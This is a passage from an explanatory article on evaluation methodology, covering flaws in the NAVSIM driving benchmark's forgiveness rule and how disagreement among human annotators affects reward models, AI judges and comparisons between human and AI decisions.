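Forgiveness can also distort the evaluation. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested NAVSIM with a planner that received no information about other road users and always drove straight ahead. Across 12,146 test scenes, the planner scored 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human drives scored 74.0.

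The cause was a numerical fault in how NAVSIM calculates a car's speed from the positions along a path before simulating it. With one combination of software versions, the errors were so large that simulated cars left the road and travelled for kilometres. The human drives ended up a median of 7.2 km off their planned paths. They failed the checks on drivable area, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, so the forgiveness rule passed every planner on those checks. The collision checks still worked, but they found few collisions because the cars were so far from the road.

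Forgiveness did not cause the fault. When Wei and colleagues replaced only the faulty calculation on 450 scenes and left forgiveness on, the human replay scored 62.8 and the blind planner 43.9. But it did make the fault harder to notice. With the fault present and forgiveness off, the human drives scored zero, which would have alerted anyone who saw the results, whereas the score of 74.0 with forgiveness on looks plausible.

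Wei and colleagues cannot say how often this has affected published results, because papers rarely report the relevant software details. Their main tests also used a simpler score than the official leaderboard, which adds synthetic variations of each scene. The fault also does not explain the erased training labels. Guo and colleagues found that no human drive in the training scenes strayed more than 5.53 metres from its planned path in simulation.

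On one newer type of Intel processor, the label program did not exactly reproduce the published labels for any of 4,992 scenes, because a numerical library behaved differently there. The human may therefore appear to fail a check on one machine but pass it on another.

Switching forgiveness off is a poor fix because it would penalise sensible manoeuvres again. In 1,589 training scenes it would also rule out all 16,384 candidates, leaving no way to rank them. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting how often forgiveness turns a failure into a pass on each check, and including a blind planner as a test of the benchmark. If the blind planner beats planners that can see other traffic, the scores are weak evidence of how well any of them respond to it.

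### Abstaining instead of passing

When the human has failed a requirement, a benchmark can *abstain*, which means leaving that requirement out of the AI's score for the scene. If it instead passes the AI, it counts the requirement as a success even though nobody has established that the AI did well.

In NAVSIM's formula, passing the AI on a penalty check that the human also failed gives the same score as abstaining, because multiplying by 1 has the same effect as leaving the factor out. The choice does matter in the weighted average. Suppose an AI and the human both fail lane keeping in a scene, and the AI scores 0.2 on progress because it barely moves, with full marks on everything else. If the benchmark passes the AI on lane keeping, the average is (5 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.75. If the benchmark abstains, both the points and the weight for lane keeping are removed, and the average falls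 to (5 + 1 + 2 + 2)/14 ≈ 0.71, because the pass no longer offsets some of the poor progress.

Results for a single requirement also become easier to interpret. When Guo and colleagues scored the released GTRS-Dense planner, it kept to its lane in 85.8% of test scenes without forgiveness and 96.5% with it. Leaving out the scenes where the human failed lane keeping would give about 96%, by a rough calculation from their figures. That is close to the score with forgiveness, but readers would also learn that the benchmark had not judged lane keeping in about an eighth of the scenes.

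The difference should be larger in training. Labeling a bad candidate as passing trains the planner to rate similar candidates highly, while a missing label only leaves it without a training signal for that requirement. But in the retraining experiment, leaving out the forgiven columns changed little. Perhaps 300 steps without the wrong labels were too few to undo what the planner had already learned from them.

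Abstaining shares a weakness with forgiveness because both depend only on whether the human failed. Abstaining removes the scenes in which the human drove badly along with those in which the rule was unsuitable. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI drives better than people needs to keep the scenes with human mistakes, because the AI has the most room to do better in them.

### Deciding whether the requirement applies

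The benchmark could instead decide from the scene whether a requirement applies. One way is to write the exceptions into the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) does this for German dual carriageways. It states each rule as "whenever the premise holds, the driver must do this" and adds the rule's legal exceptions to the premise. For example, drivers must keep to the right unless traffic is dense enough to justify using other lanes.

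Anyone can inspect a rule written like this and apply it to both the human and the AI. But the law gives no number for dense traffic, and two of the rules conflict where a lane ends, because one gives priority to the main carriageway and the other requires drivers to merge in turn. Unusual obstacles are also hard to list in advance.

DriveJudge leaves the decision to an AI model that can interpret images. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, give the model four video frames together with a map seen from above, both showing the car's path. For each of seven requirements, the model says whether it is useful for judging this scene or questionable. Ordinary code then measures how well the path meets each requirement, because such models are poor at judging exact distances. The final score is

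S = Σ gₘ wₘ sₘ / Σ gₘ wₘ

where sₘ is the path's score on requirement m, wₘ is the requirement's weight, and gₘ is 1 if the requirement applies and 0 if it doesn't. DriveJudge therefore abstains on requirements that don't fit the scene, whether or not a human broke them. If a car moves into the opposite lane to get around roadworks, it can ignore lane keeping and still check for collisions.

To train and test the model, Sun and colleagues collected human drives that had scored badly on NAVSIM-style checks. Annotators judged 33,577 two-second windows in context, labelling 15.3% as driving failures and the rest as reasonable. Most of these low scores therefore did not reflect bad driving, but forgiving them all would have excused a failure in roughly one case in seven. The proportion may differ for the scenes NAVSIM forgives, since Sun and colleagues also included drives with low scores for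 comfort or slow progress.

The test set had 1,083 windows, 23.3% of them failures. DriveJudge classified up to 84.0% of the windows correctly, and NAVSIM's score at most 66.9% at the cut-offs Sun and colleagues report. Calling every drive reasonable would have been right 76.7% of the time, so the 84.0% is less impressive than it looks. A better measure is the probability of scoring a reasonable drive above a failure, which was 0.79 for DriveJudge and 0.58 for NAVSIM's score. DriveJudge is clearly better, but it still gets about a fifth of these comparisons wrong.

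The model's training labels are also indirect, because the annotators judged whether each drive was reasonable but did not say which requirements applied. If they called a drive reasonable and it had scored badly on a requirement, Sun and colleagues labelled that requirement as questionable in that scene. If the annotators called the drive unreasonable, Sun and colleagues kept every requirement. The model may learn to treat a requirement as questionable whenever a normal-looking path violates it. Since the path is part of the model's input, evaluators should check whether its predictions about which requirements apply change when they give it a different path through the same scene.

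### Rating several paths

An evaluator can also ask people to rate several possible paths through each scene, including the one the human drove. The AI then receives the rating of the path closest to its own, or no rating if none is close. People rate the recorded drive like any other path, so a drive that drifted out of the lane can receive a low rating and a cautious alternative a high one.

Comparisons between pairs of paths suggest that this would make a difference. Sun and colleagues used 862 pairs for which GPT-4 had chosen the better path and people had checked the choice. The preferred path was the one closer to the recorded drive in 70.5% of pairs, so in nearly 30% it was the one further from what the human did. NAVSIM's score agreed with the preference in 56.5% of pairs and DriveJudge in 82.8%. These figures come from relatively clear cases, because Sun and colleagues had removed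 pairs in which both paths seemed about equally good. A rating scale can handle such near-ties better than a forced choice, since raters can give both paths the same score.

The table compares how each approach would treat two AIs that cross a line where the human also crossed it. One AI is passing a double-parked van, and the other is drifting on a clear road. The last two rows assume the judgments are correct.

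| Approach | AI passes the van | AI drifts on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| No forgiveness | Fail | Fail |
| Forgiveness | Pass | Pass |
| Abstain if the human failed | Not judged | Not judged |
| Decide whether the rule applies | Not judged | Fail |
| Rate several paths | High rating | Low rating |

Ratings take time to collect, and the raters have only the recording. If the driver swerved around broken glass that the cameras missed, raters will probably rate the swerve poorly, and DriveJudge would have the same difficulty. A test driver who takes over from an AI can immediately explain why, but recorded drives rarely come with an explanation.

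## Reading disagreement among people who rate AI responses

People also rate the text that AI systems write. An annotator typically reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response or calls a tie. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score r. In the standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, they fit the scores so that

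P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ again gives a probability. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators use the same kind of choices to compare finished models and to check *AI judges*, which are language models that compare responses in place of people.

A departure here is a choice that goes against the written rating instructions, an AI judge that applies them, or most other annotators. The majority's choice works like a rule when developers keep only that choice and treat it as the right answer.

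Usually no later outcome shows which annotator was right, so tests that rely on outcomes work only on prompts with checkable answers, such as sums. Annotators also rarely know more about the case than the AI does. Unlike a doctor who has met the patient, an annotator who reads "Is coffee good for you?" knows nothing about the person who asked. One annotator may picture a healthy student and another a person with high blood pressure. Much of the unrecorded information U is therefore what each annotator assumed.

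### How often annotators diverge, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had been published only in pooled form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The paper defines preferences as *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

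The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed the apparent causes. The table shows the causes found in at least 10% of the sampled pairs in either dataset. A pair can have several causes.

| Apparent cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
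| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Two responses often differ in length even when length didn't affect anyone's choice. Their list of causes also has no category for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Its error category covers mistakes in the responses, but if one annotator spots a false claim that another misses, the second has made an error despite having the same information.

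By contrast, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the term "disagreement" only for cases where annotators rank the two responses in the same order but grade them differently, as when one grades them "good" and "normal" and another grades them "good" and "bad". By that standard, few of the diverging pairs in MultiPref would count as legitimate disagreement. Neither approach can establish whether a particular pair reflects legitimate disagreement, because neither includes evidence from the annotators about why they chose as they did.

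### Models that pick a winner anyway

Reward models and AI judges often treat pairs of responses that raters disagreed on much like pairs with unanimous ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, then tested them and an AI judge on the same 500 new pairs. The table shows the results for the judge and for a reward model that predicts helpfulness scores.

| What the annotators thought | Gap between predicted scores, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref |
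|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Diverged | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

The judge also leaned consistently towards compliance. When annotators disagreed over a pair in which one response complied with the request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. An evaluator who scores annotators against such a judge is partly measuring whether they share this leaning.

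When people disagree, comparing an AI judge with their pooled choices often makes the judge appear to match or surpass them, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied tasks such as summarising code. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The majority of three people picks the more popular response 89.6% of the time, so a judge no better than one person agrees with that majority in 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74% of cases. The judge seems to do better than the human rate of 68%, but a fourth person would also have scored 74%. A fair comparison measures both the judge and one person against the pooled choices of other people.

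The problem grows when more than one rating is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than one selected by a method that allows for several correct ratings. When people agree, the usual comparison is sound. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so large gaps between their scores and the AI judges' scores were unlikely to come from differences among the annotators.

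### Labels that their own authors reject

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had annotators identify their own mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 items by deciding whether a hypothesis was true, false or neither, based on a premise. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every anonymized explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation.

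In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "true" but later rejected their own explanation, as did the other three annotators. Another chose "false" because the price in the premise is in cents, not $5. That annotator also later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Both labels count as errors. The remaining label is "neither", which fits because the premise gives no upper limit.

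The annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations (11%), and 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained after people reconsidered.

Majority opinion was only a partial guide to errors in these data. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the same items for an earlier project. Of the 100 labels with the fewest crowd votes, 35 were errors, more than twice the rate for an average label, but in most cases somebody who had chosen the unpopular label still stood by it. The judgments of the three other trained annotators were a better guide, since 47 of the 100 labels they supported least were errors.

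The method can miss errors when the annotators who made them stand by them. Of the 153 explanations for "neither" that their authors or peers rejected, peers alone rejected 92. The method can also count a sound label as an error if the annotator who chose it abandons it after reading someone else's persuasive explanation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the method only on English sentences that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and each of their own annotators spent about 41 hours on the 500 items.

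Preferences would need more care. An annotator who wrote "A is better because it gives the right date" can later admit a mistake, but one who wrote "I like shorter answers" has little to retract. If an annotator stands by a reason, that shows only that the reason was stable. As with adjudication by clinicians, someone still has to check whether the date was right.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

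Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when it lacks something that influenced the annotators. They call the missing influence *hidden context*. It includes unrecorded information about a case, such as facts that only the annotator could see, but also who the annotator was, which instruction they were following if a dataset mixes several, and lapses or noise in their judgment. The theory therefore doesn't separate errors from good reasons, but it describes what happens when developers pool them.

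Let u(a, z) be the value of response a in hidden context z. The data contain no z, only how often one response beats another across all contexts, written p(a, b). The *Borda count* of a response, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all responses b

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks responses by their Borda counts, or average win rates. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate matches the observed one, apart from a small correction that stops scores growing without limit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often gets the higher score.

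Suppose 60% of raters get a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 5 from B. A gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it higher, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But the average benefit is only 0.6 from A (0.6 × 1), compared with 2 from B (0.4 × 5). Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college admissions chatbot learns not to mention a grant for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes and prefer to read about other things.

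More votes would not reveal the problem. If the minority gained only 1 from B, the raters would make the same choices, but A would be better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking how strongly people prefer a response helps somewhat, but two people may mean different things by "much better".

The Borda count can even go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B's average win rate is 70%, and the reward model scores B above A. Without C in the dataset, it would score A above B. An evaluator who uses a reward model as the answer key may therefore get a different verdict on the same two responses depending on whether a third was in the dataset.

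The standard method ranks responses by average benefit if disagreement is only noise, and the noise is independent and of the same kind for every response. Developers who treat all disagreement as noise rely on this condition.

#### Detecting that something is missing

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They summarise the result as

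r² = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is how much the average scores vary from one response to another and V_within is the average spread of a single response's range. A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something the model can't see.

In a first test on artificial data, where a hidden coin toss affected only some of the options, the method correctly gave those options wide ranges. The second test used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for both together. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data shows that the method detected the mixed instructions. Because 0.53 was a result for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the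 other, evaluators should compare r² only between datasets scored with the same version.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on choices made under both the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices. Using the low end of each response's range of estimated scores reduced the 25% rate to 20% or 13%, depending on the version of the method, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points.

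The method is much less reliable for individual pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained similar models to detect diverging preferences. Their best versions rated a diverging pair as more divisive than a pair with agreement 58% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. An evaluator can use such a model to choose which pairs to investigate first, but not to determine why annotators disagreed.

### Choices with no stable preference behind them

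Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. People can be similarly inconsistent when they rate AI responses. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

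Annotators usually gave similar harm ratings to two prompts with the same meaning. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange twice, with ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 25 cases (57%), and that the person had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14. Since these cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the 57% can't be used to estimate how many ratings in general lack a plausible basis.

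The consequences may still be large. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the pooled verdict too lenient. Part of this gap could come from the scale, because an annotator who rates nearly every prompt 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

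A small test suggests that comparisons between two responses also vary, though they might be more stable than ratings out of 100. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response in 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining comparisons, they may have chosen "about the same" rather than the other response. A single slight preference against the majority is therefore poor evidence of either an error or a considered view.

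Averages can be reliable even when individual choices aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its human choices into random halves and found that the two halves gave very similar average preferences (reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975). Random slips cancel out in an average, but a bias shared by most annotators would remain and appear in both halves.

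### More than one acceptable answer

Making people choose one response can also create disagreement where there is none. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three responses and three people per prompt. A person accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases (70%). For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

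Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular response discards alternatives that a majority also supports. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, but a majority meant only two out of three participants. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The 79% is therefore not evidence of shared cultural viewpoints, and the written reasons are better evidence of them. When support had to be unanimous, 21.5% of prompts had at least two such responses, slightly above the roughly 18% expected at random.

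The argument about forced choices doesn't depend on these percentages. If an annotator finds both responses acceptable but must pick one, the log may show a departure from the majority even though nobody thinks the majority's answer is wrong.

### Does adding context reduce disagreement?

If annotators disagree because they imagine different users, telling them who the user is should make them agree more. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this. For vague queries, language models wrote follow-up questions, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure, and answers to them. Annotators then compared two responses, either with or without seeing this context. The table shows the average share of judgments that matched the most common one, for responses written without the context.

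| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points with the context, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Random choices also score high on this measure. Three people tossing coins between two responses would average 75%, or about 65% if a fifth of their choices were ties, so people were not far above chance even with the context. Agreement among AI judges rose by 8 to 11 points. The context changed which model the AI judges preferred in all three comparisons, but it didn't change people's overall preference in any of them.

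Even the small gain in agreement among people may not be due to the context. Annotators who received the context had to start by checking whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer, and a checklist can increase agreement by itself. Because the context was invented, the experiment can test whether people agree more when they have the same user in mind, but not which user the original annotators imagined.

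Context can have a stronger effect when it determines which response is better. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which every pair of responses comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. For an essay praising pineapple on pizza, for example, one context favours a focus on nutrition and history, and the other favours a focus on economics. Given the context, people agreed with the intended answer in 97 of 100 cases where it was a short criterion and 95 of 100 where it described a situation. Annotators agree on only about 65% of ordinary pairs in some datasets. But a language model generated these examples to be easy to judge with the context, so they show that missing context can explain a disagreement, not that it usually does.

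Pitis and colleagues also give a formula that separates two reasons why a model may misjudge a pair. Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two responses in context c, and D(c) the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model assumes c′, then

|Δ(c) − D(c′)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(c′)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is how much its estimate changes because it assumed the wrong context. An annotator's error splits the same way, and supplying the context can remove only the second part.

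*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to separating error from unrecorded information, because its annotators were the users themselves, who knew more than the record held. Given stored memories about the user, an AI judge predicted the user's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. A reward model trained on other users' choices and given the same memories reached 72.8%. Much of the judge's error therefore came from using recorded information badly. The 27% that the reward model got wrong could reflect facts missing from the memories, personal taste or noise. Users' own earlier choices predicted their later ones about as well (73.9%, in a much smaller sample).

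### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator can run four checks on a sample of disputed pairs. As in the medical protocol, the sample should also include undisputed ones.

1. Ask the same people again, after long enough for them to forget their first choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected ratings of how similar two responses were, repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed. It also included pairs of identical responses to catch people who weren't paying attention. Both devices would work for preferences. A stable answer can still rest on a misreading of the instructions, so this check needs the next one.

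2. Ask why, at the time of the choice, and let annotators say that both responses are acceptable or that neither is. A month later, show the reasons without names to their authors and to other annotators. Check any factual claim in a reason against a source.

3. Add context while keeping the responses fixed. Give one group a description of the user, a second group a description that should favour the other response, and a third group none. All three should fill in the same form, so that a checklist can't explain the result. If an AI judge takes part, first check that it uses the context. When Pitis and colleagues told models to rate bad responses higher, GPT-4 Turbo still sided with the ordinary preference in 39% of one set of pairs and a small Llama 3 model in 70%.

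4. Compare experts with lay raters. MultiPref allows this because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, two of the four annotators for each pair had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowd workers. Two experts choosing at random would agree half the time, so the comparison needs many pairs. Expertise matters for whether a dose is correct, but gives nobody authority over how long an answer should be.

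| What the checks show | Likely reading of the departure |
|---|---|
| The annotator changes sides when asked again, with no new reason | Noise or no settled preference |
| The annotator rejects their own earlier reason | Error, unless they merely gave in to the others |
| The reason names a fact that turns out to be true and that the majority missed | Justified departure |
| The preference reverses with the description of the user | Different assumptions about the user |
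| Experts agree with one another and lay raters don't, on a factual question | Lay raters probably lacked knowledge |
| The choice is stable, and the reason concerns length, tone or values | Difference in aims |
| The annotator finds both responses acceptable | No real disagreement |
| The choice is stable, but nobody can check the reason | Undecidable |

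## Scoring a comparison when some departures stay unexplained

Even careful adjudication leaves some departures unexplained. Suppose reviewers examine the 100 departures in the earlier log of 1,000 cases and find that 30 were justified and 20 were mistakes, but can't classify the other 50. As before, both sides were right in the remaining 900 cases. More analysis of the log won't settle those 50 departures, but the evaluator still has to report a result.

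### What each scoring policy assumes

| Policy | Human right | AI right | Human minus AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every departure as an error | 90% | 100% | −10.0 |
| Forgive every departure | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Drop every departure | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Drop only the undecidable cases | 97.9% | 96.8% | +1.1 |
| Give bounds | 93–98% | 92–97% | −4.0 to +6.0 |

An evaluator who counts every departure as an error assumes that the rule is always right. No scoring policy favours the AI more, and this one contradicts the reviewers' finding that 30 of the departures were justified.

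An evaluator can forgive every departure by passing both sides in those cases, much as NAVSIM passes an AI on any check the human failed, or can drop those cases from the score. Either way the result is a tie at 100%, because the two sides differ only in those 100 cases. The result would be the same whether 5 or 95 of the departures were justified. Both policies help whichever side did worse in the disagreements.

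Dropping only the undecidable cases leaves 950, of which the human was right in 930 and the AI in 920. This may bias the comparison, because the decided departures may not be typical of the rest. Doctors tend to record their good reasons but can't record what they overlooked, so in medical records the decided cases may contain too many justified departures, which favours the human. In driving, the bias may go the other way, because a hazard that the car's sensors missed is hard to confirm afterwards and many justified takeovers may end up as undecidable.

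Dropping the undecidable cases also differs from assuming that they resemble the decided departures, 60% of which were justified. If the same share of the undecidable ones were justified, the total would be 60 of the 100, and the human would lead by 2.0 points instead of the 1.1 that results from dropping them.

To calculate the bounds, the evaluator counts all 50 undecidable cases as correct for one side, then for the other. If none of the 50 departures was justified, the human was right in 930 cases and the AI in 970. If all were, the human was right in 980 and the AI in 920. The two sides tie if exactly 20 were justified. Exactly one side was right in each of the 50 cases, so the lowest human score goes with the highest AI score. A reader who sees only "93–98%" and "92–97%" may miss this and think a gap of one point is typical.

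Bounds favour neither side, but they depend on the reviewers' other 50 verdicts being correct. Each wrong verdict moves the difference by 0.2 points. If up to five verdicts could be wrong in the same direction, the range widens to between −5 and +7.

### When reviewers can read only a sample

Reviewers may not have time for every departure. Suppose they review a random 50 of the 100 and reach a verdict on all of them, finding 30 justified. The estimated share of justified departures is p = 0.6. Departures make up a tenth of all cases, so the human's lead is

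0.1 × (2p − 1) = 0.02, or +2.0 points.

The standard error of p is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 points. The human is probably ahead, but the sample doesn't rule out a tie. If p stayed at 0.6, reviewers would need about 93 verdicts for the interval to exclude a tie.

This interval is for a large population of similar cases. An evaluator who only wants to know who did better on these particular 1,000 already knows the answer for half of the departures, so the interval shrinks to about +0.1 to +3.9. Evaluators should therefore state whether their interval is for the cases they scored or for the larger population.

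A larger sample does not narrow the range that undecidable cases create. If half of the verdicts in a very large sample were "undecidable", in the same proportions as before, the range would still be −4 to +6. In a sample of 50, sampling error would widen it to roughly −6.5 to +8.2.

### Uncertainty that cancels out

Many logs contain no verdicts on individual cases and record outcomes only for people on whom the human acted. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound a comparison in this situation. Here the existing policy is a human who uses both X and U, and the proposed policy is an algorithm that uses only X. Each makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to test a patient for a disease. The log shows whether a patient was ill only if the human ordered the test.

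In this invented example, a doctor and an AI each decide which of 1,000 patients to test. The right choice is to test a patient who is ill and not to test a healthy one.

| Doctor's choice | AI's choice | Patients | What the log shows | Doctor's lead, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 100 | 70 ill | 0 |
| No test | No test | 800 | Nothing | 0 |
| Test | No test | 40 | 25 ill | +10 |
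| No test | Test | 60 | Nothing | 60 − 2k, if k are ill |

The doctor's total lead is 70 − 2k cases. Since k is between 0 and 60, the lead is between −5.0 and +7.0 points. The 800 patients whom neither side would test don't affect the lead, even though nobody knows how many of them are ill, because the doctor and the AI are both right or both wrong about each one.

An evaluator loses this advantage by bounding each side's accuracy separately and then subtracting. The doctor could be right in anywhere from 95 to 955 cases and the AI in 85 to 945, so the difference could be anywhere from −85 to +87 points. That range is too wide to be useful. It is also incoherent, because to reach either end the evaluator has to assume that the same 800 patients are all ill when scoring one side and all healthy when scoring the other.

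In general, let v_y(t, d) be the share of cases in which the AI chooses t, the human chooses d and the outcome is y, with 1 for "test" or "ill" and 0 otherwise. Then

human accuracy − AI accuracy = v₁(0,1) + v₀(1,0) − v₀(0,1) − v₁(1,0)

Every term on the right is a disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, bounding this difference directly gives a range at least 2α narrower than the separate calculation does. α is the width of the uncertainty about v₀(0,0), the share of cases that are healthy and that neither side would test. In the example α is 0.8, so the direct range must be at least 160 points narrower. It is exactly 160 points narrower, at 12 points wide instead of 172.

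Leaving out the 800 patients whom neither side would test saves nothing when measuring the share of tested patients who are ill, because that measure never includes them. It does help when comparing the share of ill patients who get a test, because the 800 affect the size of the gap between the two sides but not which side is ahead.

#### A test on a care programme

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on data about a programme for patients with high health needs. Doctors had chosen whom to enrol using an algorithm's risk score and their own contact with the patients. The proposed policy would use the algorithm alone. The original researchers had released the data as a synthetic version of real records to protect patients' privacy.

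Only about 1% of the patients had been enrolled, so the bounds were uninformative without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore built a smaller dataset from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 others, and assumed that unrecorded information had only a modest influence (a value of 1.2 on a scale like the one in the next section). They compared the policies by the share of left-out patients who really were low-risk. With the direct bounds, the algorithm alone did worse in every patient group they examined except white patients under 65. With the separate bounds, the result was clear only for patients aged 65 and over.

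The experiment shows that the choice of calculation can determine whether a comparison is conclusive. It is weak evidence about the programme itself, and Guerdan and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The conclusion also depends on the value of 1.2, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's algorithm seems to have overestimated the risk of untested heart patients by much more than that.

### How different the missing outcomes would have to be

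A range like −5 to +7 allows for every possibility, including that all 60 patients whom only the AI would test are ill. A *sensitivity parameter* limits how far the missing outcomes may differ from the observed ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a simple version. If μ is the rate of the outcome among people with a certain record on whom the human acted, the rate among people with the same record whom the human passed over lies between

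Γ_low · μ and Γ_high · μ

If both values of Γ are 1, the two rates are equal and the human's choice carries no further information about the outcome. Moving the values away from 1 allows for more unrecorded information.

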